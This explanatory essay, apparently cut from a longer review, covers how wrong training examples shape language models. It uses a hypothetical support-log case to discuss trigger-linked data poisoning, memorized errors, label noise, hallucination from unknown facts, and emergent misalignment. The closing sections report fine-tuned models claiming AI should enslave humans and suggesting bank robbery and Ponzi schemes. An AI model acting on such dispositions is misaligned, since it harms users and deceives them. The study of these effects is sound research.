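The researchers describe the regression as a simplified hypothesis. It predicts that poisoned examples alone can never produce more than a slight effect, and the results with Gemma-3-4b-it contradict this. It also leaves out batches and the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. The optimizer mattered in the German test, where plain gradient descent had no effect, but a common method that adapts the step size for each weight had one.

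### The agent with the sign-off

None of these experiments used support logs, so applying their results to the shop is an inference. In the regression's terms, the task is answering a warranty question about accidental damage, the trigger is the sign-off, the poisoned examples are the 100 wrong replies, and the clean examples are colleagues' correct replies to the same kind of question.

With the constants used above, if no colleague had answered such questions, the subject would account for 0.96 of the error and the sign-off for 0.03. The model would then promise cover for accidental damage to nearly every customer who asked. With about 300 correct replies from colleagues, the subject would account for only 0.07 and the sign-off for 0.71. Most customers would get the right answer, but the remaining error, mainly in threads with the sign-off, would be harder to find. Nobody has measured these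 constants for a support model, so only the direction of the change is meaningful.

A wrong warranty reply contains the error explicitly, as the risky financial advice did, so the model can probably learn it without other examples to contrast it with. Colleagues' tickets would then mainly affect where the error appears.

A hundred errors may be enough for this. In a version of the bird test with 5,000 examples, Qwen3-8B showed average persona rates of 39.4% to 61.2% when between 2% (100 examples) and 15% of the examples were poisoned. But in a set of 20,600 examples, Gemma-3-4b-it showed a rate of only 7.7% with 100 poisoned examples. The shop's log has 10,000 tickets, which is between those two sizes.

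It is less clear whether the habit would spread to other subjects. The patch affected digits that had never been mislabelled, and the old bird names affected answers about banking. In those experiments, however, every poisoned example had the trigger and no clean example did. The shop's agent probably also ends many correct answers to other questions with the same sign-off. Each of those tickets has the trigger without the error, so it adds to c in the regression. If there were 400 of them, c would rise from 30 to 430, and the part assigned to the sign-off would fall from 0.71 to 0.15.

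The regression would then leave most of the error unexplained, because it has no weight for the combination of the sign-off and a warranty question. A language model can learn such combinations, so it would most likely learn a narrow habit of promising cover for accidental damage only in warranty threads with the sign-off. A broader habit is more plausible if the agent makes mistakes on every subject, since few correct replies would then have the sign-off.

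The 300 scattered slips have no common mark, so they should not produce a conditional habit in this way. Even if many of them shared a hurried style, that style would be a much weaker cue than a fixed name.

The size of the models is another reason for caution. They had about 4 and 8 billion weights, and these experiments do not show whether larger models would separate the agent's style from the facts more easily or need fewer examples to connect them. In nearly all runs, the researchers trained only a small set of added weights. They also built the poisoned data deliberately, usually with the same name as the trigger.

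The habit could matter even after the agent has left the company. The model learns from the whole team's messages, so some of its replies may end with this agent's sign-off. When the customer writes back, the sign-off is part of the thread, and the model's next reply may repeat the warranty error. Evaluators who compare threads with and without the sign-off should also test a colleague's sign-off and tickets about deliveries and refunds, to see whether any difference is specific to this agent or to warranty questions.

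Clarke and colleagues suggest removing or standardising marks of origin before mixing data from different sources, but they did not test this. Deleting the sign-off would be easy, but the results of Geva and colleagues suggest that the agent's wording could still give the model a cue.

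## What memorized errors look like inside a network

A network that gives 7143 as the answer to 3012 + 2473 may have lost the rule for addition, or it may still work out the correct answer, 5485, and replace it before the output. Both kinds of network give the same answer to that training example, but the first is much more likely to get other sums wrong. To tell them apart, researchers have to examine the network's activations, the numbers that its layers pass on as they process an input.

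Researchers mainly use four tools to study memorized errors inside a network. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to predict something, such as the correct answer, from the activations of one layer. The logit lens applies the network's output step to an earlier layer, which gives the answer the network would produce if it stopped there. Ablation disables a component, such as a neuron, and measures what changes. Activation patching copies activations from one run into another to find which ones affect the output.

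*Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) found that simple probes could recover the correct result of a sum even when the language model gave a wrong one. But the activations also contain the two numbers in the sum, so a probe might learn to add them itself. The logit lens avoids this problem because it involves no training.

### Sums and two-step questions with wrong answers

The main addition network in *Reason to Rote* had four layers and trained on 40,000 sums of two four-digit numbers. For 5% of them, the researchers replaced the answer with a random number that differed from the correct one in every digit. Noise rates of 2% and 10% gave similar results. By step 4,000, the network gave the correct answer to nearly all the mislabelled sums. It began to memorize the wrong answers only after step 5,000, or about 250 passes through the data.

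A second task used questions about invented people. If Adam's mentor is Drew, and Drew has a crush on Helen, then the answer to "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" is Helen. An eight-layer transformer was trained on the single facts and on 6,400 such questions, 5% of which had a random wrong name as the answer. The order of learning was the same as in the first task, although accuracy on the mislabelled questions did not reach 100% in the early phase.

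The researchers then examined the finished networks, which reproduced nearly all the wrong answers. One layer before the end of the addition network, the logit lens gave the correct first digit for about 50% of the mislabelled sums and the memorized wrong digit for about 10%. Always guessing the most common first digit would be right about 22% of the time. At the last layer, the lens gave the correct digit for about 0% of the mislabelled sums and the memorized digit for about 100%. In the network for two-step questions, a linear probe on a middle layer found the correct name for more than 30% of the mislabelled questions, compared with 5% for guessing. A much larger network, built like the language model Qwen2.5-0.5B but trained from scratch on the sums, also computed the correct digit first and replaced it in later layers.

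The error also depended on a single token. When the researchers supplied the correct first digit for a sum the network had memorized with a wrong answer, the network produced the rest of the correct answer almost perfectly, although it had never trained on that answer.

### How the error depends on the rule

The correct computation might run alongside the memorized answer without affecting it. The two-step questions made this testable. The network has to identify Drew first to answer the question about Adam correctly, but it could recall a memorized wrong name without that step by linking the question directly to the name.

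The researchers removed information about the intermediate person from the activations by training a probe to find it, deleting the directions the probe relied on, and repeating this until a new probe was right less than 10% of the time. The network then gave much less probability to the memorized wrong names, especially when the deletion was in an early layer. The deletion hurt correct answers to new questions even more. So the network was using part of the correct reasoning to recall the error. A map of the network's internal connections supported this conclusion, since most of the connections that produced correct answers also helped produce memorized ones.

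The researchers then disabled attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another, to test how the network stored the errors. If it used a simple lookup table, the question would act as a key, and damage to any part of the key would lose the answer. In the two-step task, disabling the most important heads greatly reduced performance on new questions but had a milder effect on memorized answers. In the addition task, the heads that read the leading digits mattered most for correct sums. Heads that read the second digits mattered about as much for the memorized errors, but had little effect on correct sums. The memorized answers therefore drew on many parts of the input at once. This rules out a table that needs an exact match, but not one with redundant keys, which could also fail gradually.

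In the addition network, the researchers traced the change to single neurons. The network had memorized 6108 instead of 7564 as the answer to 3536 + 4028. Before memorization, the neuron with the most influence on this error was strongly active for sums between 2,000 and 4,000 and between 7,000 and 9,000. Afterwards its overall pattern was much the same, but its activation for this sum had dropped from 2.07 to 0.18. The researchers call these small exceptions "outlier heuristics". When they patched in activations from a version of the network saved before memorization, recall of the wrong answers fell sharply and accuracy on new sums rose to 100%.

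A memorized error can therefore be a local override, a small adjustment that changes the network's output for one input. The network still carries out the rule's computation on that input, and the error partly depends on it.

### Recovering a rule from 80% wrong answers

The networks in *Reason to Rote* still solved new sums. Liu and Lu studied a harder case, in which up to 80% of the training answers were wrong and the networks made many mistakes on new sums. Their networks had to add numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 113, and they began to fit the wrong answers slightly before the correct ones.

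Each hidden unit in these networks has three lists of weights, one for the first number a, one for the second number b and one for the possible answers k. In networks that learn the rule, the weights in each list rise and fall in a wave. Waves suit this task because the count returns to 0 after 112. For units that square their input, Morwani and colleagues had already worked out an exact solution. Each unit uses a single frequency ω, and apart from a constant factor its weights are

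first number: cos(2πωa/113 + φ₁)

second number: cos(2πωb/113 + φ₂)

answer: cos(2πωk/113 + φ₃)

where the shifts satisfy φ₁ + φ₂ = φ₃. Squaring the sum of the first two waves produces several terms, one of which is a wave in a + b. Multiplying that wave by the answer's wave gives a term proportional to

cos(2πω(a + b − k)/113)

which is largest when k is the correct answer. The other terms largely cancel across many units.

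Liu and Lu's main networks used units that turn negative inputs into zero instead of squaring every input, but the networks developed similar waves. Liu and Lu found the strongest frequency in each unit's answer weights, kept that frequency in all three lists and deleted the rest. After this, even networks trained with 80% wrong answers solved nearly all new sums. The deleted parts, run as a separate network, mostly reproduced the wrong answers.

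The filter forces every unit into the known form, but it does not set the shifts. In the trained networks, these already came close to satisfying φ₁ + φ₂ = φ₃, which suggests that the filter does not supply the rule itself. In another check, Liu and Lu replaced the units' original function with squaring after training. Accuracy on new sums stayed the same or improved, and the networks reproduced fewer wrong answers.

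Keeping only some of the network's units worked much less well than filtering the whole network. Liu and Lu ranked the units, either by how regular their waves were or by how strongly they could affect the output, and kept the group that did best on a separate set of sums. This improved accuracy on new sums, mainly at low noise rates. Filtering only the selected units also fell short of filtering the whole network. The rule was spread across many units and mixed with memorized errors, so the researchers could separate the two by frequency but not by unit.

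The filter depends on knowing the rule's mathematical form in advance, and nobody knows what form a shop's refund policy takes inside a language model. A rule that survives inside a network is also of little use to a customer if the network's answers no longer follow it.

### Where image networks keep wrong labels

Ketha and Ramaswamy found a similar gap between what image networks contain and what they output. They trained a network on MNIST after redrawing 80% of the labels at random, which made about 72% of them wrong. The network classified 34% of new digits correctly, while a probe on its later layers classified more than 80% correctly. The probe used the same corrupted labels, so it had no extra information about the true classes. Probes on hidden layers often did better than the same kind of probe on the raw image, which suggests that the network's features contributed to the probes'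 accuracy.

A probe built with the true labels correctly classified 95% of new MNIST digits, even when the network had been trained entirely on random labels. This is weaker evidence, because simple classifiers can classify these digits well from the raw pixels.

Earlier studies tried to locate memorization within a network. *On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks* (Stephenson, Padhy and colleagues, 2021) placed it in the last layers. In the networks tested, early layers still grouped mislabelled pictures by their true class, and late layers regrouped them by the wrong labels. Resetting the final few layers to their weights from earlier in training restored accuracy on new pictures.

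In *The Curious Case of Benign Memorization*, Anagnostidis, Bachmann and colleagues (2022) found an even sharper division. They gave every CIFAR-10 picture a random label and trained a network made of a large encoder followed by a small projector that produced the answer. They continually cropped, flipped, recoloured and blended the pictures during training, but the network still fitted all the random labels.

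To test the encoder, they compared its activations for a new picture with those for the training pictures, then predicted the new picture's label by a vote among the true labels of the 20 closest matches. This method classified 76.2% of new pictures correctly after training with the alterations, 12.4% after training without them, and 40.6% before any training. Probes detected the random labels in the projector but not in the encoder.

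The researchers' explanation is that the alterations create too many versions of each picture for the network to memorize separately, so it has to learn what those versions have in common. The resulting features also bring pictures of the same class together. However, this encoder had not learned a rule for naming classes, because the random labels contained none. The researchers supplied the true names in their test. The result shows that useful features can survive in a network that has memorized random labels. This is a weaker finding than the one for the addition networks, where the rule itself stayed intact.

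*Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (Maini, Mozer and colleagues, 2023) disputed the idea that memorization happens in the last layers. The researchers trained image networks with 10% wrong labels, then reset one layer at a time to its random starting weights and retrained that layer on only the correctly labelled pictures. For most layers, including the last ones, the network again gave nearly all the mislabelled pictures their wrong labels. The reset layer had not been retrained on those pictures, so the other layers must have held the information needed to reproduce the wrong labels.

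They then searched for the smallest number of neurons they could remove to change the network's answer on a given picture. (In most layers, a "neuron" means a whole channel, a group of units that detect the same feature.) This took 5.1 neurons on average for mislabelled pictures and 15.7 for correctly labelled ones. These neurons were scattered over many layers. Removing the neurons behind a wrong label also did less harm to the network's other answers than removing those behind a correct label, as one would expect if the wrong label is a local exception.

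More recent work suggests how both views could be partly right. Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026), in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, trained an image transformer on correct ImageNet labels. They also assigned each picture a random label and trained small classifiers on the transformer's layers to predict it, without affecting the transformer. The classifiers got almost none of these labels right after the first block, but one got about 70% right from the final layer's activations. So even in a network that has no wrong labels to memorize, the details that distinguish one picture from another become easy for a simple classifier to use only in later layers. Such a classifier may therefore detect memorized labels only in late layers, even if the weights that produce them are spread throughout the network.

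### Removing the errors

If memorized errors are overrides, removing them should restore the correct answers. Maini and colleagues designed a network to make this removal possible. Some of its neurons were always active, while others were active only when the network trained on particular pictures. Switching off the second group after training removed most of the memorized labels. The network also lost some correct answers on training pictures, mainly unusual or ambiguous ones, which fits Feldman's argument that rare examples require memorization.

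In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) trained an image transformer on ImageNet with 10% random labels. They divided its weight matrices into components and ranked these by curvature, which measures how sharply the average loss responds to a change in a component. Components used for many images rank high, while those that matter to only a few rank low because they barely affect the average. They then deleted the low-ranking components from the first and last blocks.

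The transformer then classified 66.5% of the mislabelled pictures correctly, up from 10.5%, although it had never trained on their true labels. The researchers used their knowledge of which labels were wrong to choose which blocks to edit, but the ranking did not require it.

The table compares these two methods with a version of the frequency filter that Liu and Lu applied to a transformer.

| Method | Wrong labels reproduced, before and after | Accuracy on new examples, before and after |
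|---|---|---|
| Switching off neurons, CIFAR-10 (Maini and colleagues) | 99.3% → 3.1% | 79.3% → 82.7% |
| Deleting low-curvature components, ImageNet (Merullo and colleagues) | 81.6% → 3.5% | 67.0% → 71.7% |
| Keeping 20 frequencies, addition with remainders (Liu and Lu) | 100% → 36.8% | 76.8% → 87.8% |

In all three cases, accuracy on new examples rose as the memorized labels disappeared. Memorizing the errors had somewhat reduced accuracy on other examples, but the network had still learned much of the correct pattern.

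### Facts, fluent text and support replies

Memorization is harder to separate from useful knowledge in language models. Merullo and colleagues made the same kind of edit to OLMo-2 7B, a language model with openly available training data. The edit reduced exact recitation of a set of memorized passages from 99.9% to 3.4%. The model's scores were 95% to 106% of their original level on logical reasoning, but only 66% to 74% on mathematics and 74% to 86% on questions that required recalling facts. Recall fell most for rarely mentioned facts, such as the name of a company's chief executive. When the prompt contained the necessary information, the model's score was 93% to 99% of its original level.

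Many of the invented shop's correct answers, such as the 14-day refund limit, are also arbitrary facts, so an edit that removes scattered slips might also remove correct details that appear in only a few tickets.

Memorized text can be harder to remove from a network when it is fluent. In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) trained small language models on 20,000 children's stories plus 100 items repeated 128 times. In one version the repeated items were ordinary stories, and in the other they were stories with strings of random tokens attached. They then tried to remove the memorized text by disabling the neurons most responsible for it. One method removed the random strings well and did little damage to the model. The ordinary stories were harder to remove, and the attempts did more damage. The model had also memorized these stories while still getting better at new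 ones, without the separate late phase typical of random labels. A wrong support reply is mostly normal, fluent text, so it probably resembles the repeated stories more than the random strings, even if only one number in it is wrong.

A local override is most plausible for slips where the ticket determines the right answer. If an agent misread a delivery date that the customer had typed, the model could learn from thousands of other tickets to copy dates correctly and still repeat that one misreading. A wrong tracking link is less clear, because the model may have no way to work out the right link from the ticket. The model learns the old refund limit as the rule, so that error is not an override.

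The addition network in *Reason to Rote* also needed about 250 passes through its training data before it began to memorize errors. A support model usually gets far fewer, but larger models memorize faster.

Like the digit classifiers, the networks trained on wrong labels in these studies had no unrelated behaviour that an error could change. They also had no personas, whereas researchers have found internal features linked to personas in GPT-4o. The ability to add survived beneath the memorized wrong sums, but for these reasons that is not evidence that a chatbot's wider behaviour would survive training on wrong replies.

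## Fine-tuning language models on wrong answers and the effect within the task

Most of the networks in the previous section started from random weights, but a support model starts as a language model that can already write a polite reply and copy a date. A wrong label therefore competes with what the model learned in pretraining as well as with the correct labels in the log.

### Flipped labels in three tasks

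*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* compared GPT-2, Qwen2-0.5B and Llama-2-7B, which have about 124 million, 500 million and 7 billion weights. The tasks were to judge whether a review is positive or negative, to answer a question from a passage, and to translate English into French. The researchers replaced the correct answer in 20%, 30% or 40% of the training examples with the opposite judgement, the answer to another question or an unrelated French sentence, depending on the task. They then tested each model on 1,000 clean examples.

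The table gives the results for the two larger models. Review scores are percentages of correct answers. The other scores run from 0 to 100 and measure word overlap with the correct answer or with a reference translation.

| Task and model | Clean labels | 20% wrong | 30% wrong | 40% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, Qwen2 | 94.4 | 90.7 | 81.6 | 57.7 |
| Reviews, Llama-2 | 94.1 | 91.6 | 95.1 | 85.1 |
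| Questions, Qwen2 | 68.0 | 60.9 | 51.9 | 49.7 |
| Questions, Llama-2 | 85.7 | 79.0 | 52.2 | 73.9 |
| Translation, Qwen2 | 44.8 | 43.5 | 42.4 | 42.7 |
| Translation, Llama-2 | 52.0 | 51.9 | 50.0 | 50.4 |

With 40% wrong labels, Qwen2 judged reviews only slightly better than chance, while translation scores fell by at most 2.4 points. One likely reason is that reviews have only two possible labels, so every flipped label on a positive review supports the same wrong answer, and the correct answer leads by only 60 to 40. The wrong translations were unrelated French sentences, which have little in common and are still examples of good French. Scattered slips in support replies are more like those sentences than like flipped review labels.

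Of the three tasks, question answering comes closest to testing for carelessness, because the passage contains the right answer. Both models lost about 7 points when 20% of the training answers were wrong. Counting answers would not predict this loss, since 80% were correct and the wrong ones mostly differed from one another. But a model writes its answer one token at a time, so unrelated wrong answers that start with the same word, such as "the", may together make the model more likely to start with that word. The study did not test noise rates below 20%, so it is unclear how much of the loss would remain at the shop's 6%.

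Some scores rose as the noise increased. Llama-2 did better on reviews at 30% noise than at 20%, and much better on questions at 40% than at 30%. Chance probably explains much of this. The researchers repeated Llama-2's review test at 40% noise with three more random seeds, which set the order of the training data and other random choices. Accuracy was 95.7%, 83.5% and 27.2%. The last figure is far below what guessing would give, so that model must have reversed many answers or given them in the wrong form.

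The choice of examples also mattered. GPT-2's accuracy on reviews fell from 91.3% to 75.5% when the researchers flipped the labels of 40% of the examples, chosen for their influence on the model. When they chose the examples at random, which is closer to how mistakes arise in a log, accuracy fell only to 82.3%.

The researchers also tested errors in the input, keeping the answers correct. In the same shares of training examples, they added typing errors to about 10% of the words or grammatical errors to about 15%. None of the 54 resulting scores was more than about 2 points below the score for clean data, and some were higher. Customers' spelling mistakes should therefore matter much less than agents' wrong answers.

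Peng and Jin (2026), in *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data*, trained GPT-2 from scratch with random errors in half of the tokens it had to predict. Its loss on clean text rose from 2.87 to 3.59 per token. If a model learned the correct pattern perfectly but gave half of its probability to random tokens, its loss would rise by ln 2, or about 0.69. That accounts for nearly all of the increase of 0.72, so the model seems to have learned the pattern despite the errors.

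### Which layers change

*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* also compared models trained on noisy and clean data layer by layer. It used CKA, which measures how similarly two models arrange the same test examples relative to one another, with 1 meaning an identical arrangement. The lowest value for two models trained on clean data with different seeds was 0.89, which the researchers contrast with values of 0.11 to 0.42 under noise.

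Early layers changed little. The largest changes usually came in later layers, where a probe or the logit lens could already recover the answer, although Qwen2 did not follow this pattern in translation. Attention patterns, which control how information moves between tokens, also changed little. The researchers infer that noise mainly changes the feed-forward parts of the network, which process each token separately, but they did not isolate those parts.

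Training on errors also changed how the models represented examples they still answered the same way. When 40% of the review labels were wrong, Qwen2's last-layer similarity was 0.61 for reviews whose predicted label stayed the same and 0.26 for reviews whose predicted label changed. Accuracy can therefore understate how much wrong labels change a model, but these measurements do not show whether the changes in representation affect other tasks.

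### Why pretrained models resist random errors

Earlier work found that BERT was more resistant to noise. Tänzer, Ruder and Rei (2021), in *Memorisation versus Generalisation in Pre-trained Language Models*, randomly changed up to 50% of the labels in a name-finding task. After BERT learned the general pattern and before it began memorizing the errors, it went through a settling phase in which its scores stayed level for several passes through the training data. With 30% noise, its score on held-out text in this phase was only 0.9% lower than with clean labels.

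The same network without pretraining had no settling phase. But pretraining does not guarantee one. A pretrained image network began to memorize immediately, and so did the pretrained language models that Merdjanovska and colleagues trained on real labelling errors.

When Tänzer and colleagues removed most of the sentences that contained a particular class of name, BERT needed about 25 examples to predict that class at all and about 100 to predict it with some accuracy. A language model might fail to learn a false rule that appears in only a few replies for the same reason, although larger models may need fewer examples.

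The method of fine-tuning can add further resistance. LoRA, a common way of training only a small set of added weights, keeps each original weight matrix W fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices:

new W = W + BA

If W has d rows and k columns, B has r columns and A has r rows. The number r, called the rank, is much smaller than d or k.

Kim, Kim and Lee (2024), in *Towards Robust and Generalized Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Noisy Label Learning*, compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on BERT. One task was sorting short questions from bank customers into 77 topics. The table shows the percentage of questions sorted correctly at the best point in training and on average over the last few passes.

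| Wrong labels | Full fine-tuning, best | Full fine-tuning, last passes | LoRA, best | LoRA, last passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40%, uniform | 84.3 | 72.6 | 86.8 | 85.8 |
| 40%, class-dependent | 66.9 | 54.6 | 64.5 | 61.8 |

With uniform noise, LoRA kept nearly all of its best accuracy because it was less able to memorize the wrong labels. It gave much less protection against class-dependent noise, such as the noise from an outdated refund rule. With noisy labels, LoRA also fitted the correct examples less well.

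*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* found no such advantage for LoRA. When 40% of the labels were wrong, GPT-2 classified 73.9% of reviews correctly with LoRA and 75.5% with full fine-tuning. But GPT-2 trained on the reviews for only three passes. In the bank task, the two methods differed much less at their best points in training than at the end, so LoRA's benefit may appear mainly after long training.

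*Why LoRA Resists Label Noise* (2026) attributes this resistance to LoRA's limited capacity. A rank-r change to a d × k matrix has r(d + k − r) degrees of freedom, so it cannot fit every possible set of labels when there are far more examples than that. A rank-16 change to a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has 130,816 degrees of freedom, compared with about 16.8 million for full fine-tuning. The shop's log contains only 300 scattered slips, and LoRA usually changes many matrices at once, so limited capacity alone would not stop a support model from memorizing the slips.

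### Correct answers that carry new facts

Even true training answers can cause mistakes. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2-S on short factual questions with correct answers. Before fine-tuning, they had the model generate 170 answers to each question, using different sets of example questions in the prompt. If none was correct, they classed the fact as unknown. They then varied the share of unknown facts in the training set.

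The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Its accuracy on held-out questions peaked after 5 to 10 passes, when it had learned most of the known facts and few of the unknown ones. At that point, leaving the unknown facts out of training made almost no difference. After 50 passes, the model had learned every training answer, and the unknown facts had clearly reduced its accuracy on held-out questions. When the training set contained only unknown facts, that accuracy fell from 37.5% at the peak to 25.8%. On questions that the original model had answered reliably, it fell from 95.6% to 55.8%.

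The researchers fitted a simple formula to results from all the training sets:

accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

K is the number of known facts that the model has learned to answer, divided by the size of the training set, and U is the same fraction for unknown facts. For types of questions absent from the training set, the coefficients on K and U were 3.2 and −3.0. Learning where obscure places are could therefore make the model worse at naming the founder of a company. Gekhman and colleagues conclude that the model, though trained on true statements, probably learned to generate answers that had no basis in its earlier knowledge.

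They also replaced the unknown answers with "I don't know" in a training set where half of the facts were unknown. At its peak, the model trained on this set answered 58.7% of new questions and got 61.8% of those right. It therefore gave wrong answers to about 22% of all questions, compared with 57% for the model trained on the original answers. It also gave fewer correct answers, 36% instead of 43%.

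### How unfamiliar examples shape guesses

*Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) explains how training on separate facts could produce a habit. When a model cannot connect a training question with its answer, it can still lower its loss by learning which answers are common among unfamiliar questions. As with the password tickets, the best guess gives each answer a probability equal to its frequency. This guess does not depend on the question, so the model can also use it for new questions it cannot answer.

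Researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on multiple-choice questions. In one training set, the answers to familiar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D, but the answer to every unfamiliar question was B or C. The model favoured the right letter on familiar test questions. As the test questions became less familiar, its predictions approached an even split between B and C, even when the right answer was A or D.

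In another test, Kang and colleagues trained a model to answer "I don't know" to unfamiliar quiz questions. The model then gave that answer more often as new questions became less familiar. When they instead spread the same number of "I don't know" answers randomly over the training set, familiarity no longer affected how often the model gave that answer. The model learned to give it selectively only when the training data tied it to a recognizable kind of question.

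### A habit of guessing or damaged memory

Later studies confirm that training on unknown facts does harm, but they disagree about the cause. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, trained Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models on equal numbers of known and unknown facts. In their main example, accuracy on known facts left out of the training set rose to 93%, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown ones. Accuracy stayed high when they trained only on known facts. With LoRA and several similar restraints, it still ended between 78% and 84%. In a more realistic test with 15,000 general instructions and answers, accuracy on known facts fell by 7.4 points from its peak.

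To test whether a habit of guessing caused the fall, the researchers trained a model to name the country of each of up to a million invented places. Some places had names built from parts of real ones, such as Bergadena, and others had random codes, such as Loc_fcfb46ee. If answering unfamiliar questions teaches a model to guess, both kinds should do about the same harm. With a million places, however, the realistic names lowered accuracy on known facts by 39 points and the codes by at most 4. With 10,000 places, the researchers also tested two intermediate kinds of name. Accuracy fell more the more closely the model's internal representations of the names resembled those of real cities, from 2.1 points for codes to 10.3 for realistic names.

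Kaplan and colleagues conclude that new facts interfere with similar old ones. In their simplified account, one training step on a new fact changes the score of an answer to an old question by

learning rate × A × S

where A measures how far the step favours that answer and S measures the overlap between the new subject and the old one. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece therefore also pushes the answer for Milan toward Greece.

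The experiment is strong evidence against a habit of guessing that affects every question equally. It is weaker evidence against the conditional habit that Kang and colleagues describe, because a model can easily distinguish a random code from the name of a city and might guess only for codes. Kaplan and colleagues also measured whether a model lost answers it once had, while Kang and colleagues studied what it produced when it had no answer. A model could keep the answers it had and still guess when it had none.

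Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, found that the mix of known and unknown facts within a topic can matter more than the overall share of unknown facts. They used invented people and four kinds of fact: birth year, death year, university and subject studied. They first taught the model some of these facts to control which ones it knew, then fine-tuned it for three passes. When all the fine-tuning facts of one kind were unknown, accuracy on known facts of that kind fell by more than half. Accuracy fell less on the other kinds and on real-world questions.

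Even a few unknown facts did severe harm if the training set contained no known facts of the same kind. Keeping known facts in the set reduced the harm. Learning unknown facts weakened the model's attention to the person's name, so it relied more on the surrounding words. The problem spread most easily to questions with similar wording.

All of these tests used short or tightly structured answers. *Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) tested long ones by fine-tuning Qwen3-4B on answers to general requests. The training set had three versions, in which the original model could recall all, half or none of the specific knowledge that the answers required. All three versions had the same prompts and the same 302 refusals.

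| Known claims in the training answers | Refusals when asked for 500 biographies | Claims supported by evidence in the other answers |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 4 | 39.1% |

Training on unknown claims nearly eliminated refusals, even though the training set contained the same number of them. Making half the claims unknown did about as much harm as making all of them unknown, whereas Gekhman and colleagues found a steady decline. The more cautious model was also less informative, producing 2,679 supported claims compared with 4,268 for the model trained on half-known claims. This comparison used only one model and one source of training data.

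### Slips and replies with an unseen source

These results suggest that a support model can learn different things from wrong and correct replies. A reply that misreads a date contradicts a pattern the model already follows, so the model will probably learn the error late, as an isolated fact, or not learn it at all in two passes over the data.

The studies of new facts did not test false statements about familiar subjects. Gekhman and colleagues avoided them because learning them would mean replacing old knowledge instead of adding to it. Peng and Jin offer indirect support. With errors in half the training targets, loss rose by 17.9% for summarizing news articles and 31.5% for translation. They attribute the difference to the longer, more informative inputs in summarization, although the two tasks also differ in other ways.

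Some correct replies contain details from a screen that the model cannot see, such as a delivery day. The model can reproduce each day only by memorizing it, but it can easily learn that replies to such questions name a day. According to Kang and colleagues, it may then guess a plausible day for the next customer. Correcting all 600 errors in the log would not prevent this.

If 2,000 of the shop's replies contained details of this kind, they would outnumber the wrong replies by more than three to one. The results of Dang and colleagues suggest by analogy that the greatest risk would come from topics where the model can't work out any reply from the ticket, even if those topics make up a small part of the log. Some delivery tickets that include the courier's record would give the model examples in which the day can be worked out from the input.

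Errors tied to individual order numbers should do less damage to other knowledge if order numbers behave like the random codes in Kaplan and colleagues' experiment. Errors about products with similar names could interfere with one another more.

A short training run may do more to limit damage to a model's existing knowledge than to stop it from inventing answers. The models of Kaplan and colleagues learned the format of the answers in the first one or two passes, before they learned most of the new facts. A support model could likewise learn to name a delivery day within two passes, without memorizing any particular day, and so could still invent one if training stopped early.

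Most of these studies tested only the trained task or other factual questions. Kaplan and colleagues also rated general answers, and Becker and colleagues tested their main models on coding and arithmetic. None tested for harmful or malicious answers to unrelated prompts, so they provide evidence about carelessness and fabrication but almost none about broad misalignment.

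## Fine-tuning on bad advice and its effect on general behaviour

Since 2025, researchers have tested for broad misalignment by fine-tuning language models on bad answers in a narrow field and then asking them about other subjects. The models often give harmful answers on those subjects too. These experiments are the strongest evidence that wrong training answers can create a disposition.

### From insecure code to bad car advice

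In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o to answer programming requests with insecure code without warning the user. The model's answers to questions unrelated to programming then included malicious advice, deception and claims that AI should enslave humans.

*Conditional misalignment* describes two comparison datasets that help narrow down the cause. Models trained on secure code showed no broad misalignment. Neither did models trained on examples where the user requested the same insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Because the code was equally insecure with or without such a request, Betley and colleagues suggested that the implied intention made the difference. An assistant appears malicious when it hides a flaw from an unsuspecting user, but not when it supplies a flawed example on request.

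Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) extended the experiment from code to advice in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields: health, law, education, careers, personal finance, car maintenance, mathematics and science. GPT-4o then answered each question three times, once correctly, once with an obvious error and once with a subtle one. The obvious errors were often cartoonish, such as telling people never to see a doctor. The subtle ones contained more technical detail and were harder to spot.

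The researchers fine-tuned separate copies of GPT-4o, each on one set of correct or wrong advice, and tested them on 44 prompts. They counted an answer as misaligned if it showed an intention to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Every model trained on wrong advice gave some misaligned answers, and none of the models trained on correct advice did. When a user who needed money quickly asked for ten ideas, a model fine-tuned only on wrong advice about car maintenance gave suggestions that included robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

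Subtle errors led to slightly more misalignment than obvious ones. The scoring may explain part of this gap, because models trained on obvious errors more often gave absurd or satirical answers, which the researchers classed as incoherent and replaced with new samples.

The effect also appeared when the model had no wrong answers to imitate. Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for some of its own answers, to train OpenAI's o3-mini to be inaccurate. The model became misaligned, and in its written reasoning it sometimes mentioned a new character, such as a "bad boy persona". A reward is a single number, so the model could not have picked up the malice from the wording of the training answers.

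In the fine-tuning experiments, GPT-4o wrote every wrong answer in the training sets because a prompt asked it to, so the errors were deliberate and probably shared a style. The errors in a support log are scattered slips by human agents, with no common purpose.

### A feature linked to a toxic persona

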